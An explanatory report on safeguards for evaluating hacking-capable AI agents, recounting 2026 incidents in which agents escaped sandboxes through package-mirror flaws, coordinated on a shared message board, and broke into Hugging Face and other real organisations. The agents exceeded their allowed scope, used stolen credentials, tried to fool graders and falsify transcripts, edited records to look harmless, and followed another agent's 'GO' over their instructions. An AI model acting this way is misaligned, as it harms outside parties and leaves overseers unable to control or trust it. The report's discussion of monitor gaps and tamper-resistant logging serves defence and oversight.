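# Monitoring, tripwires, grader separation and incident response in evaluations of AI agents that can escape a sandbox

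## What are these safeguards, and why is isolation not enough?

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, so it can act over many steps instead of giving a single answer. Before releasing a new model, a developer usually tests what an agent built on it can do, including hacking. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these evaluations, and so does the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models from several developers. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, usually a container or a virtual machine, that should keep them from affecting anything outside.

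Isolation is not enough because a sandbox is software, and an agent that is good at finding software flaws, the skill being tested, may find one in the sandbox and use it to escape. Evaluators therefore add other safeguards. They log and monitor what the agent does, plant tripwires and decoys, keep the program that scores the agent out of its reach, and prepare a procedure for handling incidents. These are all old ideas in computer security, but it is less clear how well they carry over to AI agents.

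### An example setup

Many cyber evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a typical setup. The model gets a fictional scenario and learns that a secret string (the flag) is on another machine on the network. It then has to break in and retrieve the flag by whatever method it finds.

Suppose an evaluator runs such an exercise as follows. The agent's commands run in a container, a group of processes that the operating system walls off from the rest of the machine. Containers share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, so the evaluator puts the container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with a kernel of its own. An agent that gets out of the container is then still inside the virtual machine. Around this sandbox are four other parts:

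- a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of public software libraries, so that the agent can install tools without contacting the internet;
- a target machine, which has a deliberate weakness and holds the flag;
- a grader, the program that decides whether the agent solved the task (some developers call it the scorer);
- a log store, which keeps the network records and the transcript, meaning the agent's messages, its tool calls and their outputs, and its reasoning where the evaluator keeps that.

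The model runs outside the container, on the developer's servers. The harness, the software that runs the agent, connects the two. At each step it sends the model the task and the transcript so far. The model writes its reasoning, called the chain of thought, and then a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command in the container, adds the output to the transcript and sends the updated transcript back to the model. The loop repeats until the agent submits a flag or uses up its budget. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a set of plug-ins released in August 2025 for the institute's open-source evaluation software, Inspect, follows this design. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it.

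An agent that escapes this sandbox does not take the model with it, because the model runs outside it. If the evaluator stops the harness, the agent stops, but any program the agent has already started on another machine may keep running.

### Why evaluators switch off the production safeguards

The public version of a frontier model comes with filters. For hacking, the important filters are classifiers, separate programs that examine requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. If an evaluator leaves them on, they stop the agent, and the score measures the filters rather than what the model could do for somebody who got round them. The developer also needs to know what the model can do without filters to decide how strong they have to be. OpenAI gave this reason in its August 2026 technical report on the break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.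 The same reason appears in AISI's *Incident Report* on its own tests and in Anthropic's account.

The number of safeguards removed varies between evaluations. In the runs that Anthropic describes, the models kept their safety training but lacked the classifiers and misuse monitoring of the public versions. OpenAI's agents also ran without the production system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run.

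After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tried to estimate how much such safeguards help. In preliminary experiments, it applied auto-review to a set of the runs behind the break-in and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. It also built a new evaluation of how often agents attack infrastructure outside the task, and found that the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product, could cut the rate to less than one percent of the baseline. OpenAI was testing its own products and already knew what to look for, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

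The need to measure full capability justifies removing safeguards that block the agent or change its behaviour, but not those that only watch it. A classifier that alerts a person without interfering with the agent has no effect on the score unless that person stops the run. OpenAI had aimed its chain-of-thought monitoring mainly at internal coding. It extended the monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its frontier models after the incident, but measuring full capability had not required it to wait.

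### Why isolation is never complete

With the production safeguards off, containment depends mostly on the sandbox. AISI sorts isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the agent may use), host (whether it can escape to the host machine) and network (what it can contact). Each has gaps that an evaluator can narrow but not close.

The network is the most obvious weak point in isolation. An agent with no connections cannot do much hacking, since it has to reach the target and often needs tools that nobody installed in advance. As a precaution, OpenAI used a package mirror so that containers would not contact public registries directly, but in July 2026 agents got through the mirror to the internet through previously unknown flaws. Any service that the sandbox can reach is in effect part of its boundary, so a bug in that service may let an agent out. AISI instead gave its agents open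 internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a capable human attacker would have it.

Isolation can also fail because of a configuration mistake, even if the agent does nothing clever. AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation for Inspect explains that if an evaluator supplies no network configuration, Inspect generates one for Docker, a common container program, with the network off. A custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default, so omitting one line leaves the sandbox connected to the internet. Even when included, that line restricts only processes inside the container, so a web search tool that the harness runs stays online. At Anthropic, a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, Irregular, left machines connected to the internet although the model had been told in its prompt that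 they were not.

On the host side, AISI warns in the same documentation that a capable model may get root (full administrator rights) inside its container, and that evaluators should not rely on a restricted user account to contain an adversarial model. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which its *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* presents as the first benchmark to test systematically whether agents can break out. The harness is another escape route, and every sandbox needs one because text has to leave the container at every step. AISI has noted that a sandboxed agent might use that text to attack Inspect's own code.

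Isolation also does little to stop an agent from learning about its surroundings. In another AISI test, a sandboxed agent worked out which organisation was running it, an employee's full name, the cloud provider, and how the institute routes and authenticates calls to models. Knowing how its traffic is routed presumably makes it easier for an agent to plan an escape or hide one.

Many tests could be isolated far more tightly than this. AISI's documentation describes an internal network on which the agent's container and the target can contact only each other, and a task that requires no downloads doesn't need a mirror. Such a setup removes most of the routes above. Isolation can still fail through the harness, the host machine or the people who write the configuration, so evaluators still need to find out when it has failed.

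### A precedent from 2024

OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, the safety document for the company's first reasoning models, describes an early case. A version of o1-preview from before the final safety training was attempting a capture-the-flag challenge, but a bug had prevented the target container from starting. The model scanned the network, found a management interface on the host machine that a misconfiguration had left open, and used it to get the flag without solving the challenge.

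OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting. It said its infrastructure did not rely on the container or virtual machine boundary for security. It also saw elements of power seeking, because the model had gathered more resources once its goal proved impossible. The episode is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets the score in a way the test's designers did not intend. In its December 2024 system card for the finished o1, OpenAI reported that it had not observed this on its cyber tasks.

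When AISI released its toolkit the following August, it still named accidental damage to infrastructure as the main current concern. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic and AISI have disclosed incidents of their own.

### The five practices

In its report on that break-in, OpenAI divided security controls into prevention, detection and mitigation, and argued for several independent controls of each kind. Under this scheme, the five practices are not interchangeable.

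Logging and monitoring mainly help detect harmful actions. A monitor is a program, a model or a person that examines an agent's activity and can raise an alert or block an action. Monitoring prevents harm only if the monitor can stop an action before it runs. If nobody examines a log during a run, problems go unnoticed at the time, but investigators can use the log to reconstruct the run months later. Egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox, is worth logging.

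Tripwires are another detection safeguard. A tripwire is any condition that should never occur in a legitimate run and raises an alert when it does, such as a connection from the agent's container to the grader in the example setup. A canary file, which is a decoy file or credential with no legitimate use, can also serve as a tripwire. One example is a fake cloud password on the virtual machine outside the container. Nobody has to judge what the agent was trying to do, because no legitimate run would touch the decoy, but there is no alert if an agent misbehaves without touching it.

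A honeypot host applies the same idea to a whole machine. It is a closely watched decoy server that no legitimate run needs to contact. It detects activity outside the task and may also limit harm slightly, since an agent busy with a decoy is not attacking a real system.

Grader separation is a preventive safeguard. It is a form of privilege separation, which splits a system into parts with different permissions so that control of one part does not give control of the others. If nothing in the agent's container can alter the grader, the agent cannot award itself a pass. This protects the test result more than the outside world. It is also harder than it sounds. In Inspect, the grader's code runs outside the container but can run commands inside it. When it does, its verdict may depend on files the agent could change.

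Incident response limits harm. It requires someone with the authority and means to stop the run, cut network access, revoke stolen credentials, preserve the logs and warn outsiders.

Grader separation is thus the only one of the five safeguards meant mainly for prevention. The others matter once something has gone wrong, so it is very important that they work quickly.

### Three cases

Whether a safeguard works also depends on what the agent is doing. A *boundary crossing* is any action by the agent that the evaluation does not permit, whether or not the agent knows this. A *deliberate breakout* is a boundary crossing in which the agent works to defeat its isolation and has reason to know that this is not permitted. A *concealed breakout* is a deliberate breakout in which the agent also tries to keep its overseers from noticing.

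The table applies them to the example setup. Its last two columns are expectations from how each safeguard works, not measurements.

| Case | Example | Likely to catch it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary crossing | Somebody left the internet on, and the agent attacks a real company's server in the belief that it is the target | An alert on traffic to any address outside the test network | A monitor that searches the chain of thought for plans to break rules, since the agent has no such plan |
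| Deliberate breakout | The target is down, so the agent forces its way out through the package mirror to look for the flag online, and its reasoning states the plan openly | A monitor that examines the chain of thought | An alert on direct connections from the container, since the traffic leaves from the mirror |
| Concealed breakout | The agent takes the same route, keeps the plan out of its reasoning and deletes traces in its container | The mirror's own records in a log store that the agent cannot reach, or a canary credential that it takes for a real one | A monitor that examines only the reasoning, or a log inside the container |

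These definitions depend heavily on the phrase "reason to know", and some evidence supports that emphasis. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, a test in which Anthropic gave its models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something useful outside. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox, or accessed or tried to access what lay there, 21 to 32 percent of the time. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2 percent or less. Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the models, so the higher figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary runs. But the size of the drop suggests that many crossings happen because nobody told the agent where the boundary was.

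Some real cases are hard to classify. The o1-preview run was a boundary crossing, but OpenAI described it as ordinary troubleshooting, which suggests that the company did not regard it as a deliberate breakout. AISI's agents crossed a boundary without escaping, because they acted against real people over an internet connection that the institute had allowed them.

Concealment is even harder to classify, because it matters whom the agent is trying to deceive. One of AISI's agents used fake identities to try to get malicious code past the maintainer of an outside software project, who refused to approve it. OpenAI found that its models had tried to trick the automated grader, sometimes by tampering with their own outputs or message logs, but found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. Hiding a breakout from the people running the test would be more serious, and the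 incidents of 2026 offer little direct evidence of how well the safeguards would work in that case.

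## What noticed the agents that crossed their boundaries in 2026?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have each published an account of agents that crossed a boundary during testing in 2026. As far as investigators could tell, the agents were not trying to hide from the evaluators, so they should have been fairly easy to catch. Yet AISI took about three days to notice and Anthropic about three months. OpenAI had several early signals but took almost eight weeks to understand what had happened. In most cases, a side effect such as an overloaded server or traffic over an unusual network led to the discovery, rather than the evaluators' own monitoring of the agents.

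### OpenAI's early signals, May to July

The trouble at OpenAI started in training, before any evaluation. OpenAI trains its models partly by having agents attempt tasks in sandboxes and rewarding success. Many of these sandboxes had no internet access, and agents installed software through the package mirror, a product called Artifactory that OpenAI ran on its own servers. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's later reconstruction, an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files on Google Drive, which the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get out through the mirror and failed, but it wrote a file there in the process.

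Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload it. Agents with other tasks found the notes and added their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because they all shared a login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw and reached the internet through the mirror for the first time, partly using information from the notes.

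Around the time of that first escape, an internal team at OpenAI noticed unauthorized internet access and an agent using the message board, but the observation led to nothing. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the company's security response in July were not aware of the board or its significance.

Also on 26 May, agents in a different research workload, which did allow some web access, found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed publicly. They used the tokens to create a repository on the platform and set up a relay there for their own web traffic. This happened more than six weeks before the July breach. OpenAI has found no evidence of a link between the two, and it reports no alert about the May activity.

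In June, OpenAI began training the experimental model behind most of the July attack. OpenAI never meant to release this model, and trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the programmer Willison (2026), dates the start of training to 11 June, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The message board and the route to the internet were open during this training.

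The first automatic alert came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool detected a port sweep, which is a scan of many machines for open services, inside the research network. Agents were by then taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and had obtained administrator rights on the mirror the day before. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the mirror to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The responders had found most of the important facts two weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued.

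A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the mirror, which went down late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and this time the responders found an unauthorised user, unauthorised storage areas and scripts that could run commands. They took the mirror offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. By 01:16 UTC on 6 July they had a rebuilt mirror running with the known flaw blocked. Rebuilding the mirror wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

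OpenAI shut something down only after an outage, perhaps because a broken package server, unlike a port sweep, stops everyone's work. The responders also treated the problem as a compromised server, so they repaired it. The agents kept the same tasks, still without chain-of-thought monitoring.

### The second escape and the breach at Hugging Face

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror came online, agents were on the internet again. They had found another previously unknown flaw in the mirror. By the end of the day they had a new message board.

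OpenAI could have caught more signs. On 6 July the rebuilt mirror blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their containers. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly, and when OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, it went through the mirror instead. A blocked connection from the virtual machine outside an agent's container would make a very good tripwire, but OpenAI lists no alert between 5 July and 19 July.

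Agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about ExploitGym. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent got one of Hugging Face's production servers to disclose secrets, and at 16:07 UTC agents first ran their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from a single process to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one). By 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also opened a draft change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached production.

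Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The record starts two days before the breach, presumably because it includes preparation elsewhere. The agents launched the attack from a sandbox they had taken over, which a customer rented from Modal, a cloud provider.

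In updates to its first public account, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one as a relay and one to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI found these cases in its own review and said it was notifying the owners of the services.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the breach first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system in which a language model sorts through security data to separate real signals from daily noise. The company identified the compromise by correlating several signals. It cut the agents off on 13 July. The last action it recovered came almost 58 hours after the agents first obtained secrets from its servers.

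The agents did most of this over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal would page a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that nobody had looked at some of the signals right away. Even so, it caught in under three days what OpenAI had missed on its side. Detection was easier for Hugging Face because strange commands stand out on a production server. In OpenAI's evaluation the agents were supposed to hack, so the same behaviour was much harder to tell from normal activity.

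When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual identity-related calls by the mirror's accounts. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face. Agents in ExploitGym runs were then breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Some of them ran on another unreleased model and had regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the mirror's storage.

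Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials. They also gained full control of a server outside their container and then of the cluster it belonged to. Within three hours of the alert, the secrets they had read included credentials for sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these against the tool. When agents act this fast, a response that takes hours may come too late to protect the monitoring itself.

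The link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own incident, and had also found the hostname of OpenAI's mirror in its investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face what it had concluded and made its involvement public on 21 July.

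In that first announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That fairly describes the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days before OpenAI's alert. If the agents had not gone on to attack OpenAI, the company might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face followed up on the hostname.

### How many agents took part

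OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July and does not cover OpenAI's detection and response. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board.

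OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them used the board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent ran on the experimental model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

Within a few hours of the first message on the board, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and another confirmed that it worked, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined the attack. METR identified 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours and were active when the attack began, and over 90 percent of them took part.

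A simple alert on the number of new entries would probably have worked, without interpreting what the agents were saying. By 20 July, the part of the mirror that served as the board contained about 20 million files and folders. METR examined a sample of the entries that were not messages and judged that fewer than 5 percent looked like ordinary use of a package mirror.

The total of 1,200 is probably about right, because METR's main set of transcripts came from a text search for agents that had used the board. The number of agents in the attack and the explanations of why they joined are less certain, because METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. METR found that its analysis agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Some transcripts also contained tool calls that the agents under study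 had faked.

Investigators disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed they wanted to steal the test solutions. METR concluded they mostly wanted to learn how the grader worked. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, but thought the grader would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so this effort did not raise their scores.

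At least one fall in activity happened without anyone stepping in. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped around the start of 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut off access. METR could not find out why they stopped.

### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic discovered its incidents through a review prompted by OpenAI's announcement, not through an alarm. On Thursday 23 July, the company began checking its cyber evaluations for signs that its model, Claude, had reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all cyber evaluations. By Friday it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, all in or through environments run by its partner Irregular.

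The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Occasional spot checks would almost certainly have missed them, since someone reading a thousand random transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing one. A targeted search took two days. Before that, nobody had searched for the evidence, which in the oldest case had been in the transcripts for about three months.

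Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a made-up company whose name happened to match a real website. The agent had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers the impact of this incident the most serious of the three.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code, believing the registry was part of the exercise. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, one of the fastest detections in these incidents. The detection didn't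 lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic.

In the last run, an internal test model that could not reach its target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. The model eventually concluded that the company was real, and it stopped.

The victims did not raise the alarm either. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

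In all six runs, the model's reasoning at some point raised the possibility that the systems it had reached were real. The Opus 4.7 agents recognised this and carried on, in two runs because they decided that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A monitor that searched the reasoning for such doubts, as well as for plans to break rules, could have flagged every run.

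### AISI

AISI was the quickest to notice. The actions it found took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, starting four days after OpenAI's public warning. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and tested seven models on them in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, the team had declared an incident, ended all the runs and isolated the machines. A review of all 122 runs then found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs.

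AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 rate is far higher than Anthropic's six in 141,006, but the two are not directly comparable because AISI counted any action outside the scope of one hard test with open internet access, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations across a wide variety of runs.

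The Tor alert was partly luck. The agent used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, and the monitoring reacted to that unusual route, not to the attack. Since AISI permitted ordinary web traffic, the same actions over a normal connection might not have triggered an alert. AISI says its general security monitoring picked up the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

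Besides the maintainer who refused the malicious code, a member of the public distrusted it and opened it only in an isolated environment. As with PyPI, these outsiders helped to limit the damage, but AISI learned about the activity from its own alert.

AISI's agents also cooperated. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and followed the instructions. This resembles OpenAI's message board on a tiny scale. It mainly involved another developer's model, so the behaviour probably isn't specific to how OpenAI trains its agents.

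AISI and Anthropic both announced plans for an independent review by METR. Until METR reports, the descriptions of what their agents did and believed are based on the two organisations' own reading of the transcripts.

### Why the agents crossed the boundary

Tasks that the agents could not complete contributed to boundary crossings at all three organisations. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. At Anthropic, the agents in two of the three incidents had failed to reach their simulated targets. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to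 believe that no solution existed within the rules.

AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed, so impossible tasks don't fully explain it. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they could put more effort into reasoning, and an agent with an impossible task presumably uses more of its budget. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the task from the effect of having longer to explore.

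The agents at Anthropic and AISI also lacked clear instructions about scope. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The company thinks explaining which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering or to keep their attacks off the open internet, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed these instructions.

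Stating the boundary clearly should help an agent that has misunderstood the situation, but it may do much less for one that already knows where the boundary is. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions to use only one particular flaw in the target, with a warning that any other method would fail. They discussed this rule at length and then put enormous effort into getting round it. METR found that many agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and joined anyway.

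On the other hand, OpenAI has evidence that the wider setup matters a lot. After the incident, it tested how often agents attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and reports that the rate can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. OpenAI found a similar result for Codex, and the 100-fold drop is larger than the one Anthropic measured in its Siren test. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so it's unclear which caused the drop, and "can fall" suggests that the figure is the best result rather than the typical one.

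Even a 100-fold reduction might not have prevented the breach. By a crude estimate, it would have left about seven of the 700 agents in the attack. METR found that a single agent obtained the first working credentials for Hugging Face and found the first way into its servers, and that these discoveries then spread over the board. When agents can share what they find, the outcome depends on whether any of them succeeds, and with tens of thousands of agents, even a very low rate leaves many chances for that to happen.

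Training had also made the experimental model more inclined to behave this way. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind it and found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent took control of its machine to change the time, and received the reward. OpenAI believes such rewards reinforced the behavior.

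The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the assigned target. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated the message as authorisation. A few agents read the board, concluded that the others were attacking real infrastructure, refused to take part and left, but none of the published accounts describes an agent alerting the staff.

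The incidents lasted so long because of the organisations' own mistakes. OpenAI gave many isolated agents one shared service and one shared login. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular checked before the tests began that the machines were offline. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. None of the three had live monitoring on the evaluations concerned that could recognise an agent acting outside its task.

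### How long each incident lasted

In the table, "first signal" means the first time a person or system at the organisation flagged the activity, even if nobody acted on it. The OpenAI incidents count as deliberate breakouts because the agents defeated their isolation and many wrote that they were going beyond their task. They do not count as concealed breakouts because the tampering METR found was aimed at the automated grader, not at staff. The Anthropic and AISI incidents count as boundary crossings because the agents used internet access that was already open and had no isolation to defeat, though some knew or suspected that their targets were real.

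| Incident | Start | First signal | Source of the signal | Time to containment | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first escape | 26 May | Late May | An internal team that saw the message board and the internet access | 40 days, until OpenAI took the mirror offline on 5 July | Deliberate breakout |
| OpenAI, second escape | 8 July | 19 July | A security tool that flagged unusual calls by the mirror's accounts | Almost 12 days until responders began stopping runs, 5.5 hours of it after the alert | Deliberate breakout |
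| The same agents, as detected by Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | Correlated security signals, sorted by a language model | About 2.5 days | Deliberate breakout |
| Anthropic and Irregular | April | 23 July | A review of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's announcement | 12 to 16 weeks from the earliest incident, but the same day once the review began | Boundary crossing |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | General security monitoring that flagged Tor traffic | About 3 days, the last hour of it after the alert | Boundary crossing |

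## What must be logged, and where must the log be kept?

All three organisations used records to work out afterwards what their agents had done. Anthropic found its incidents in transcripts up to three months old. OpenAI found that an agent had first written a file to the company's package mirror on 20 April, about three months before the company understood the problem. Reconstructing events this way only works if the log covers the right activity and the agent could not change it. Many of OpenAI's agents aimed to change their logs, and nearly a hundred got false entries into their transcripts.

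### Five layers of record

The example setup can produce five kinds of record. They differ in what they show and in how easily an agent that has taken over the sandbox could alter them.

The model's messages and chain of thought are the best evidence of what the agent was trying to do. The model produces this text on the developer's servers, so an agent that controls the sandbox can't edit it afterwards. The model could write misleading reasoning in the first place, but there was little sign of that in July. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents planning to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the grader and found no evidence of it, although many of these agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions. METR isn't sure why they didn't try to manipulate their reasoning too. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the models may have learned not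 to worry about a grader reading their reasoning.

The second layer is the tool calls. The harness records each command outside the sandbox, so that part of the entry is reliable. The output is only as reliable as the sandbox that produced it. The entry proves only that the harness sent the command, not that the command ran.

A host record fills that gap by listing the processes that started and the files that changed, whichever tool call caused them. It also covers background programs, which can keep running long after the call that launched them. METR found one that posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

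How far a host record can be trusted depends on where the recording program runs. An agent with root can edit logs inside its container. A sensor in the surrounding virtual machine is safe from this unless the agent takes over the virtual machine, as two OpenAI agents did on 9 July. A sensor on the underlying physical machine is safer still, but it mostly records coarse data on disk, memory and network use instead of individual commands. OpenAI is now adding host-level sensors to detect unusual workloads and agents that gain extra privileges.

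Network flow records show which machine connected to which address, when, and how much data it sent. A gateway outside the sandbox can create these records, so an agent would have to take over the gateway to alter them. But encryption usually hides the content, and traffic that leaves through the package mirror appears to come from the mirror. The mirror therefore needs its own log that ties each request to a run.

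A log of this kind helped OpenAI reconstruct the events of 26 May, when agents misused a web cache, a service that gave some workloads limited access to web pages. The company's timeline lists the first write to a Hugging Face repository at 20:04 UTC, the setup of a relay at 20:49, and the relay's first use at 20:54.

The last layer covers identity and cloud-control activity: logins, new accounts, reads of stored secrets, and commands that create or change machines. The cloud provider or identity service keeps these records, so a compromised sandbox can't alter them unless the agent also gets administrator rights over that service. They are useful for detecting an agent that is gaining power. On 26 June, for example, agents created two administrator accounts on the mirror within nine minutes, which an agent has few legitimate reasons to do. The mirror is a poor place to keep the only record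 of those events, because the agents controlled it.

OpenAI's shared login made identity records less useful, because when agents use the same credential, investigators can't tell from a login record alone which one acted. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads in early July. It has since begun setting up a common baseline of identity, network and cloud-control monitoring across its research environments, which suggests coverage had been uneven.

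The layers work best together. At AISI, the network record showed data leaving through Tor, but the team had to review the agent's activity to learn about the malicious code. An evaluator who can keep only two layers should probably choose the harness's transcript, which shows what the agent was doing, and the gateway's network record, which is hard for the agent to fake.

### Keeping the log out of reach

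A log is safest in append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted until a set retention period ends. Each component sends its entries to the store as events happen, using a credential that only lets it add entries. If an agent takes over the sandbox at 14:00, it can't change or delete entries the store received before then.

Append-only storage protects existing log entries, but it can't ensure that later entries are accurate or that they arrive. Once an agent controls the sandbox, it could make the sandbox's own sensors send false entries or stop sending them. The evaluator can at least make gaps noticeable by numbering the entries and having each sensor send one every few seconds, even when nothing has happened.

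The store should also be unreadable from inside the sandbox. Records of a cyber test may contain working exploits and stolen passwords, which could help later agents just as the material left in the mirror's storage did on 19 July.

Administrator rights over the log store also have to stay outside the research environment. If the secrets that OpenAI's agents read that day had included the store's administrator password, append-only storage might not have helped, because an administrator can often turn that protection off.

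Some of the evidence from 2026 was much less well protected. METR studied a copy of the message board that OpenAI made on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator access to the cluster running the mirror. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. It considers significant alteration unlikely but can't rule it out.

Hugging Face's reconstruction has a similar weakness. In the passage Schneier quotes, the company says it recovered the agents' actions from their logs on an external code sandbox that the agents had taken over. Those logs were very useful, but a more careful attacker could have deleted them. AISI saw something like this on GitHub, where an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its proposed code change.

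### The hash chain

Append-only storage makes a log hard to change. A hash chain makes changes detectable, including changes by an administrator. It uses a hash function H, which turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length. If m(i) is the i-th log entry and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then the hash for that entry is

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ m(i))

with a fixed starting value h(0). Because each hash depends on the previous one, the latest hash depends on every entry so far.

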